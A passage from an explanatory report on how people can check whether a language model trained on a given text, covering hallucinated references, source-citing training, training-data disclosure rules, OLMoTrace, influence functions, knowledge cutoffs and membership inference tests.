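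The models distorted real references more often than they invented new ones. Of the references that failed the strict test, only 6% had no detectable resemblance to a known publication, and most of the others were close to a real title. The models made fewer errors in subjects with a lot of text online. The share of references without a strict match was 26.6% in artificial intelligence and 50.1% in structural engineering. All ten models also did worse when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work.

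The real works that the models cited had a median of between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields as a whole. A highly cited paper appears in the reference lists of hundreds of other papers, so a model can learn its title and authors without training on the paper itself. A correct reference is therefore better evidence that the training data mentioned a work than that it included the work.

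Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report results in *HalluHard* that fit this explanation. They asked models research questions and required a reference for every factual claim. An automated judge then checked whether the reference was correct and whether the cited work supported the claim. The table shows the share of claims that failed each check.

| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content |
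|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no web search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Without web search, the models were much better at naming a real paper than at describing its contents correctly. The researchers suggest this is because titles appear all over the web, while the details are often only in the full text.

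Web search reduces wrong references, but a page a chatbot has just found is not evidence of what it trained on. Chatbots also invent some of the addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems with web search or research tools. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When three newer models used a tool that checked each link, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell below 1%.

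### Asking again in a separate session

One way to detect an invented reference is to ask the model about it several times in separate conversations and check whether the answers agree. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had each model they tested produce 1,000 titles in computer science, and a web search found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's. They then asked the same model in three separate sessions who had written each title, and measured how much the lists of authors overlapped.

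For GPT-4, the overlap separated real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.878. Asking the model ten times whether the work existed did about as well, with an AUC of 0.887 for the best wording. For ChatGPT and a Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking whether the work existed.

The sessions have to be separate because a model tends to stick to its earlier answers, as Bard did after saying that Baidu had developed it. In the *HalluHard* tests, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Naser found that repeating the original request also helps. Of the references a model gave in at least two of three separate attempts, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once.

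The check fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also fail for a real but obscure work if the model has learned the title without the authors. Looking the title up in a library catalogue is more reliable, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge.

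Models may also become more consistent in the details they give for invented references as those references spread. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that the share of cited works with no match in scholarly databases was steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply in 2023. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. A model trained on enough copies of the same invented reference could give the same authors for it every time.

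For a real book, a consistent answer would show only that the model associates the title with the author, which it could have learned from any review.

*HalluHard* also found that, in a set of short questions, models often declined to answer about invented papers and artworks but tended to guess about obscure real ones. A chatbot that correctly rejects a made-up book in a test may therefore still give false answers about a little-known real one.

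### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can also train a model to cite the documents it learned from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, introduced this approach with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They took an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters and trained it further in two stages:

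1. They continued its pretraining on the documents with the identifiers inserted, so that it learned to predict an identifier from the text before it.
2. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with replies that gave the answer followed by the identifier of the document that contained it.

For a question *z*, an answer *r* and an identifier *c*, the second stage maximises

log P(r | z) + log P(c | r, z).

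The model therefore learns to answer first and then to name a document that goes with the answer. The researchers tested it on the other half of the documents, whose identifiers had appeared only in the first stage. When its answer was correct, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. The surnames helped somewhat, but with random eight-digit identifiers it was still right 39.8% of the time, far more often than by guessing.

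Success depended heavily on where the identifier was. Putting it once at the beginning or end of a document generally worked poorly, probably because the model learned to associate it with the whole document rather than with each fact. Putting it after every sentence worked, but this increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting it once at the end did work if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before naming the identifier. The model needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. The software also prevented it from producing nonexistent identifiers.

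Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on real text. Their collection included Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, as well as fictional documents written too late for the original model to have trained on them. They used titles as identifiers, and a language model wrote titles for web pages that lacked a good one. The training had four steps:

1. They added the title at the end of each piece of a document.
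2. To teach the model to go from title to fact, a language model wrote questions that named a document and asked about its details, along with the answers.
3. To teach it to go from fact to title, software grouped related passages from different documents. A language model then wrote questions that required several of these passages, with answers that cited the title for each fact.
4. After continued pretraining on all this material, they fine-tuned the model to answer new questions with citations.

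The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct, for a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4.1 was given three example answers with citations but had no special training.

| Documents | Fine-tuning only | Titles added at the end | All four steps | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
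| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Fictional documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | – |

A model can answer questions about a paper well without being able to name it. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, compared with 66.6 for the trained Qwen model, but GPT-4.1's citation precision was zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the software limited Qwen to titles in the collection while GPT-4.1 could write anything, and GPT-4.1 could not have known the titles that a language model had made up for web pages.

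The full method was a large improvement, although about two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. Another experiment, with only the fictional documents, helps explain why simply adding titles does so little. More passes through the documents and their titles made the model better at naming the title of a complete document, which it did 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%, but no better at citing. When it had only the question and its own answer, it named the right title 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%. The full method achieved 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

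The model did more than guess titles that sounded right. On average, 207 of the 6,822 titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the correct title did. Even for the questions whose wording helped least, citation precision was about 40%.

The main drawback is the amount of generated text this requires. Huang and colleagues added 2.75 billion tokens of it to a collection of 390 million, about seven times the original amount. In a separate test, precision was still rising at 16 times the original amount. Doing this for a pretraining collection of several trillion tokens would be very expensive. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources that are worth citing, such as Wikipedia. That would make a chatbot's references more useful, but it would not help a novelist or blogger whose work the developer had chosen not to label.

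### Supporting an answer and causing it

For the questions about Wikipedia and web pages, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other questions, they checked whether the citation matched the document on which the question was based. Neither method tests whether the model learned the fact from that document, which is what an author wants to know.

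A document supports a statement if a reader could conclude from it that the statement is true. This depends only on the document and the statement, so anyone with both can check it. A training document *d* caused an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Let θ be the model's weights and θ₋d the weights after the same training without *d*. The effect of *d* on the probability of answer *a* to question *q* is then

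E(d) = log p_θ(a | q) − log p_θ₋d(a | q).

If a hundred documents say that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, even though the model learned the fact from all of them together. The question of which text an answer came from may therefore have no single correct answer.

A text can also cause an answer that it does not support. GPT-4 presumably attributed a nonexistent book to Hillier and Lieberman because it had trained on text about their real one.

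In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the document that supports an answer is almost always the one the model learned it from, because each fact was in only one document, apart from the reordered copies. With real text, these can easily be different documents. The Qwen model had already learned many facts from Wikipedia before Huang and colleagues trained it on their labelled articles, so it could cite an article for something it had learned elsewhere. Even with the fictional documents, it may have learned a fact mainly from the generated questions and answers, which restated the fact in many ways, rather than from the document it cited.

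A user can test whether a document in a conversation affected an answer by asking the same question in a new chat without the document. If the answer stays the same, the document was not necessary, although the model may still have used it. The same test for a book in the training data would require a second model trained without the book, which no developer makes. If a chatbot cites *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* for the Belgica's winter in the ice, a reader can confirm that the book describes that winter. This doesn't show that the answer came from the book, because the book would support the answer even if the developer had never used it.

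## Checking a claim against the training record

Anyone with the complete training record can look up whether a developer used a particular text, but few people have that record. *Position*, a paper urging developers to report how much of their test material was also in the training data, reviewed 30 language models and found that only four had training data available under open-source licences. For the others, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses, or is legally required, to disclose. In a lawsuit, a court may also let the other side's experts inspect the data.

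### What a full record contains

The core of a full record is the documents themselves, in the form the model trained on. A list of dataset names is a poor substitute, because filters remove many documents before training and software may rewrite others. The record should also show which texts the developer added in post-training, how heavily it drew on each dataset, and how many copies of each document remained. For example, the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes, deliberately includes the March 2020 version of Wikipedia three times.

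The public training record for the Falcon models is incomplete. According to *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), the developers released 600 billion tokens of a five-trillion-token web collection but did not describe exactly which part they had used for training. A blogger who finds her review in the public sample therefore can't be sure that Falcon trained on it, and if she doesn't find it, it may have been in the unreleased part.

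Ai2's record for the OLMo 2 32B assistant is much more complete. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give its size by stage:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Middle stage | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

Post-training data makes up less than 0.04% of the tokens, but Ai2 needed it to find the likely origin of the false August 2023 cutoff. The middle-stage figures leave out sources that were already in the pretraining data, and the search index Ai2 built from this record leaves out the same repeats. A search can therefore show that a document was in the data but undercount how often the model trained on it.

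### What closed developers disclose

Developers of closed models usually describe their data by category. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) lists publicly available information on the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that a program called ClaudeBot collects freely available web pages. These descriptions are so general that readers can rarely use them to tell whether a particular text was in the training data.

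The European Union now requires more. Its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a form that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out. The form covers every stage of training and asks for:

- the amount of text, in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
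- the latest date on which the provider collected data
- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type
- the largest 10% of the internet domains the provider crawled, measured by the amount of content taken from each (smaller companies can list fewer)
- whether the provider used licensed data, data from its own users, or text generated by other models

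Two of these items bear on disputes that chatbots' answers could not settle. The section on user data includes mail services, so a complete answer from Google would have to cover Gmail. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mention Gmail, which is some evidence that Google didn't use it, but the summary gives only an example of the user data. In the section on generated text, providers are supposed to name any model on the market whose outputs they trained on. If Moonshot published a complete summary for Kimi K3, the summary would have to show whether the company had trained K3 on Claude's answers.

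The obligation began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the European Commission could not enforce it for another year. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Many companies waited to publish summaries of their training data. In early 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries in the required form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began and about three months after the model's release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covering its next major model, followed on 2 September.

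AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It graded 38 of them, using criteria based on those in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Most summaries received about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could check which pages that version contained. The only summary from a Chinese company was MiniMax's.

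Companies have since published more summaries, but the list of missing ones has also grown. AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later counted 46 models without a summary. In late August the Commission used its new powers to send formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries or taken part in informal talks. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients.

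California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must state, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. Like the European form, the summary doesn't have to list individual works.

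Even a perfect summary of either kind would probably not show Julian Sancton whether a model trained on *Madhouse at the End of the Earth*. Under the European rules, a provider doesn't have to name a public collection of books that falls below the 3% threshold. For licensed books, it only has to tick a box and give the type of data. The European Commission decided that listing individual works would go beyond the "summary" the law calls for, and its AI Office will not check whether a provider used a specific work. At best, Sancton would learn the name of a dataset he could download and search.

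A blogger has a slightly better chance of finding out whether a model was trained on their posts. If providers published their lists of domains, a large blog might be on them, although the lists would not show which posts the developer used. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

### How OLMoTrace searches the data

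Even when training data is public, it is hard to find one sentence among trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace automates this search for answers from three OLMo models. A user clicks a button under an answer, and a few seconds later the tool highlights phrases that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

The tool first looks for the longest matching spans. A span must appear at least once in the data, must not start or end mid-word, and must not run past the end of a sentence or line. It also must not be part of a longer span that meets these conditions. For instance, if "spent a winter in the ice" matches, the tool ignores the match for "a winter in".

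Comparing every possible span with every position in the training data would take far too long. Ai2 therefore prepared a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there (strictly, in order of token numbers). If the answer contains "the Belgica spent a winter in the ice near Antarctica", the software finds where the text from "the Belgica" onward would belong in this list. The entries that share the longest beginning with that text are next to it, as in a dictionary, so the software only has to check the entry on either side to find the longest match.

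Each lookup repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, so even a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 steps (2⁴² is roughly 4.4 trillion). In practice, Ai2 splits the index into 12 parts and searches them at the same time. The software repeats the lookup from every token of the answer, then discards any span that lies inside another.

Most of the remaining spans are ordinary phrases, so the tool ranks them by rarity. It multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data:

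P(span) = f(t₁) × f(t₂) × … × f(tₖ),

where f(t) is the share of all tokens in the data that are t. The lower the product, the higher the span ranks. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻¹⁰, while two tokens that each appear once in ten million give 10⁻¹⁴, so the shorter span ranks higher. Liu and colleagues had first ranked spans by length alone, but this produced less relevant documents. The tool keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length in their tests (458 tokens).

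For each of these spans, the software retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans and duplicate results, then sorts the documents by BM25. This standard search-engine score is higher when a document shares more unusual words with the question and answer. In tests on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a single machine without graphics processors.

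The results are often only loosely related to the answer. GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five to be relevant. A human expert who rated an earlier version of the tool put these figures at 63% and 46%.

### What a match does not prove

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer or as support for it. The model may have learned a phrase from any of hundreds of other copies, from similar sentences in different words, or from general patterns in the language. For example, when an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits, which is only one possible source because many people have written that phrase. If more than ten documents contain a phrase, the user sees a random selection of them.

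A match also doesn't make a statement true. OLMoTrace found ten documents containing the model's sentence about the construction of Seattle's Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair, but ten websites can repeat the same mistake, and a sentence can be misleading out of context. Ai2 advises users to check whether matching documents come from sources they trust, and the tool gives the original web address for most pretraining documents.

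The absence of a match is also weak evidence. A model can learn a fact from one text and express it in other words, and OLMoTrace then finds no match. Searching the data for sentences from the blogger's review is a better test of whether it was included than tracing the model's answer. Infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, can run this search for any text.

### Estimating a document's influence

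Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how its answer would change if the developer retrained it without a document *d*. If ℓ(a) is the model's loss on the answer, ℓ(d) its loss on the document and *n* the number of training documents, the estimated effect of *d* on the log probability of the answer is

E(d) ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

If the gradients ∇ℓ(a) and ∇ℓ(d) point in similar directions, training on the document also made the answer more probable, and E(d) is positive. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training loss curves around the final weights. The same push changes some combinations of weights more than others, and H adjusts for this.

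For a model with 32 billion weights, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers use approximations. According to *TiKMiX* (2025), researchers at Anthropic applied one to models with around 50 billion weights in 2023. But every document still needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for a whole pretraining collection takes roughly as much work as training on it again. Liu and colleagues call the method intractable for trillions of tokens. Researchers can save work by scoring only the documents that a text search finds, but they may miss influential ones with different wording. *TiKMiX* instead estimates the combined influence of groups of documents. This could help a developer decide how much Wikipedia to use, but it would not help someone who wants to know about a single page.

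The estimates can also be wrong. The formula assumes that training reached a point where the loss could not easily fall further, but developers usually stop training large models well before that. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers actually removed examples or gave them more weight.

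In November, *Under the Influence* (2026) tested the method on pretraining data. Earlier evaluations had not explicitly checked whether high-scoring documents had the property that was supposed to explain the model's behaviour. The top documents were relevant on average but did not always have that property, and the results varied with the behaviour, model size and approximation. For now, a high score is better treated as a reason to investigate a document than as proof that it caused an answer.

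### Stated and effective cutoffs

Even an accurate record can mislead readers about what a model knows. A developer may correctly report that its data includes Wikipedia from March 2023, while the model mostly reproduces older versions of the articles. Cheng and colleagues defined a model's effective cutoff as the date of the version that best matches the model, and showed how to measure it without access to the training data.

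They collected about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then gave the first 512 tokens of each version to a model and calculated its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. For each month they averaged the results, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and rescaled the averages:

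r(m) = (P(m) − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Here P(m) is the average perplexity for month *m*, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest monthly averages. The effective cutoff is the month in which r(m) is zero. The low point is often broad, so a period is a better reading of the result than an exact date.

| Models | Wikipedia in the training record | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
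| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | About March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | Wikipedia's own site excluded | About January 2020 |

The RedPajama model was almost four years out of date on these articles. Its training data was public, so to find out why, the researchers could search it for text resembling each article and compare each match with the article's monthly versions to find the closest one. Over 80% of the copies were from before 2023. Many were in Common Crawl, where even a recent collection contains many old pages.

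Deduplication had failed to remove many of these copies. FalconRW's data included two versions of an article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. In C4, another web collection, two copies of an article on Natalie Portman differed only in their spacing. RedPajama's crawl data contained the same text about Adam Sandler ten times. The model trained on several old copies of such pages but typically only one copy from the official 2023 version of Wikipedia.

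A comparison between two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. One was trained on the Pile, which deliberately includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and its perplexity had a sharp low point for that month. The other was trained on a deduplicated Pile without the extra copies. Its effective cutoff was earlier because deduplication removed the deliberate copies more effectively than the accidental ones.

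Asking a developer to leave out a website may not keep its text out of the training data. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's domain, but Wikipedia text still got in through sites that had copied it. A company could truthfully state that it never crawled a blog and still have trained on copies of every post.

Records can also contain plain errors, as with the Pythia model whose documentation apparently listed the wrong version of its dataset.

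Later studies have measured cutoffs by asking models about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found three different cutoff dates for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024 (June, according to *Re-Search*, 2026), but the model's knowledge became unreliable after September 2023. When asked, the model gave September 2021. Early versions of ChatGPT had that cutoff, and many web pages mention it, so GPT-OSS may have repeated a common statement about OpenAI's models.

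Stated dates can be accurate when developers define them carefully. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5: February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests financial knowledge, measured the model's cutoff as February 2025. For Gemini, the stated and measured dates were both March 2026. In its summary of V4.1's training data, DeepSeek gives only a date of May 2025 for some material and a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026.

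A single cutoff date may not describe a model well, because the effective cutoff can differ by subject. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts whose correct answers depend on the year, phrasing each question three ways. Some answers were current as of about 2023, and others were correct only for earlier years.

These measurements show where a model's knowledge becomes sparse, but its training data can still include a few later texts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that the actual cutoff can be up to a few months after the stated one. It recommends using the release date as a strict upper limit, provided that the weights have not changed since and the system prompt adds no newer information. A book whose text first became available after that date cannot have been in the training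 data. For an earlier book, the dates alone are weak evidence of whether it was included.

Researchers who apply the perplexity method to closed models can't look up the cause of a mismatch. Cheng and colleagues also found early effective cutoffs for Mistral and Llama 2, but Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they could not verify these results as they could for OLMo.

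### Checking one claim when the record is open

Suppose an OLMo assistant tells a blogger that it trained on her review of *Madhouse at the End of the Earth*. She can check this as follows:

1. Find the exact name and version of the model, and the datasets its developer lists for each stage of training. Confirm that the public files are the ones used in the run and not a sample or a later edition.
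2. Compare the dates. If she published the review after the model's release, the claim is false.
3. Choose several unusual sentences from different parts of the review and search for each one. A single match may come from someone quoting her. As a check on the search itself, include a sentence that is known to be in the data.
4. If nothing matches, search again with shorter phrases, since a changed comma or space can prevent an exact match. Cheng and colleagues used BM25 to find similar documents and accepted those that differed from the original by less than 20% of their characters.
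5. Open every match and read its web address and surrounding text to find out whether it is her own page, a copy on another site or a short quotation.
6. Note the stage and the number of copies, allowing for datasets that the developer repeated or the index left out.

If her page is there, the assistant's statement was true. To find out whether the assistant had any basis for it, she would also need to know how it answers the same question about reviews that are not in the data.

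## Testing whether a text was used when the record is closed

Julian Sancton can't search OpenAI's training data for *Madhouse at the End of the Earth*, but he can test how ChatGPT handles the book's own words. The tester gives the model part of the text, rather than asking about its training, and measures whether it does better than it would with a text that was new to it. This is a form of membership inference, which means estimating from a model's behaviour or internals whether a given text was in its training data. Another form probes the model's internal activations, but this requires access to its weights. With every form, it is hard to know how well the model would have done if it hadn't been trained on the text.

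### Tests that need only the model's replies

The most direct test is completion, which means giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues with the exact words that follow. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* uses a standard passage of 50 tokens. The model is given the first 25 and has to produce the other 25, always picking its most probable next token. A long exact match is unlikely to be luck. Even with a one-in-two chance of guessing each token, a model would get 25 in a row about once in 34 million attempts.

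A chatbot's failure to complete a passage is weak evidence that the text wasn't in its training data, especially as chatbots often refuse to recite books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models, but most of their attempts yielded no more than a tenth of the book.

One test has the model fill in a missing name. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) used 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names, and the researchers replaced that name with a blank. A book's score is the share of blanks the model fills in correctly. Always answering "Mary" would score 0.6%, and one of the researchers, working only from the passages, scored 0%.

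GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter novel and 57% on *1984*, but averaged 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.6% on Pulitzer Prize nominees. The prompt stated that the passage was in the model's training data. That would make the answer to a direct question about training worthless, but it does little harm here because the model still has to produce the right name.

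In one case, the researchers could check the result against training data. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. One of BERT's training sources was BookCorpus, whose makers had described it as free books by unpublished authors. The researchers searched BookCorpus and found the novel.

A high score still doesn't show that the developer used a copy of the book. GPT-4's scores rose with the number of Google results for phrases from the book, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains the link, since a popular book has more copies and more quotations online. The test also suits a history like *Madhouse* poorly, because other accounts of the voyage name the Belgica's crew too.

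*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests a model with multiple-choice questions. Another language model writes three paraphrases of a passage, and the model under test has to pick the original from the four versions. Models tend to favour certain positions, such as answer A, so the test presents the versions in all 24 possible orders. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers treated a score clearly above the average for books published after the model's training as evidence that a book was in the training data. ChatGPT chose the real passage nearly 80% of the time for *The Hobbit*, while people did badly on the same questions.

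The n-gram coverage test is a more lenient form of completion. (An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens.) In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, the researchers gave a model the first half of a text, sampled 50 or 100 different continuations, and compared each with the real second half:

coverage = (tokens of the real ending that lie in a matching run of at least L tokens) ÷ (all tokens of the real ending).

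Suppose the real ending has 200 tokens and L is 5. A continuation that matches one run of 12 tokens and another of 8 has a coverage of 20/200, or 10%. The tester can keep the highest score among the continuations, because one close match is stronger evidence than many poor ones. On passages from 100 books, this test separated old, famous books from new ones with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5.

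All these tests have trouble with models that are good at guessing. Janicki, Chamezopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tried three of them on six models. They used about 100 scientific papers from late 2020, which they assumed were in the training data, and about 100 papers written after the models' cutoffs. The table shows how often each test classed a passage as part of the training data.

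| Test | GPT-4o, older papers | GPT-4o, newer papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the real passage | 74.5% | 68.8% | 91.8% | 82.3% |
| Filling in a name | 61.2% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| Completion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out the real passage 82% of the time in papers it could not have trained on, probably by distinguishing the style of a scientific paper from that of a paraphrase. The name test was also easier than the original, because these passages could contain other names as clues. Across all the models, and on a second set of Wikipedia articles, the AUC of the three tests stayed between 0.42 and 0.56. The researchers could not confirm that the older papers were in the training data, which may have lowered the scores. But a high score is weak evidence that a model trained on a text unless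 it is compared with the score for similar text the model has not trained on.

### Tests based on the loss

If a tester can get the probability the model gives each token, the simplest score is the average loss on the text. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that the text was one of them. But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, and differences in difficulty between texts affect the loss far more than a single round of training would.

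A reference model helps to separate the two. This is a second model that resembles the first but has not trained on the text, and the score is the difference between their losses:

r(x) = L_reference(x) − L_target(x).

Suppose the target model has a loss of 2.0 on a review full of stock phrases and 4.0 on a more original one, while the reference model has losses of 2.1 and 4.6. The target's loss is 0.1 lower than the reference's on the first review and 0.6 lower on the second, so the second is more likely to have been in the training data, even though the first has the lower loss. The ideal reference would be the same model trained without the text, but no developer makes one, so outsiders usually have to use a smaller or older model. They often can't be sure that it wasn't trained on the text too.

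Other versions try to correct for difficulty without a second model. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well and is easy to predict. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20%, on the theory that a text the model was trained on should contain fewer very improbable tokens.

### Members and non-members from different years

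Researchers have reported good results for many of these methods, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the results could not be trusted. Earlier researchers had no access to the training data, so they built their own test sets, typically taking members from before a model's cutoff and non-members from after it. Das and colleagues told the two groups apart without using the model, and did better than the best published method on all eight datasets they examined. Four of them are shown here. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that a test wrongly calls members.

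| Dataset | Measure | Best published method | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia articles) | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (passages from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers from two consecutive months | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

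Their methods were very simple. For WikiMIA, they classified an article as a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. This rule found 52.3% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, which was better than the published methods. A program that only counted words found 94.7%. For another set of papers, the researchers looked at the years in the citations. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a particular conference.

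This means that the published methods' scores on these datasets can't show whether the methods detect membership or just the date. The same doubt applies to the coverage test, which did about as well on BookMIA as counting words did. When its developers compared older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia articles, its AUC for GPT-4o was 0.55, compared with 0.83 for different articles from different years. Part of that drop may be because two versions of an article share much of their wording. The multiple-choice test also takes its baseline from books published later than the suspect ones.

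In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the groups comparable by using Pythia, whose developers shuffled its training data and released copies of the model saved at many points during training. For each copy, text used before it was saved is a member and text used afterward is a non-member, so the two groups differ only by chance. Programs that never looked at the model scored no better than guessing, as expected if the groups are comparable. Six published membership tests also did no better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. None of the six used a separately trained reference model. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have succeeded by using many such models, at great expense.

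### Copies, near-copies and famous lines

A model can also pass a test for a text that its developer left out. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tested this with models trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. The researchers collected every 50-token document opening that a model could complete, which came to 151,598 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then removed these passages from the data and retrained each model from scratch. The retrained models could still complete up to 40% of the removed passages.

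Near-copies explain much of this. The researchers had removed only exact matches, and they found close variants elsewhere in the data for every surviving passage they looked up. When they also removed any text that shared a run of five tokens with a passage, the figure dropped to about 1%. The remaining cases were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed an original passage by itself. A long, distinctive completion is therefore still good evidence that the model trained on those words in some form, but not that the developer used a particular file or website.

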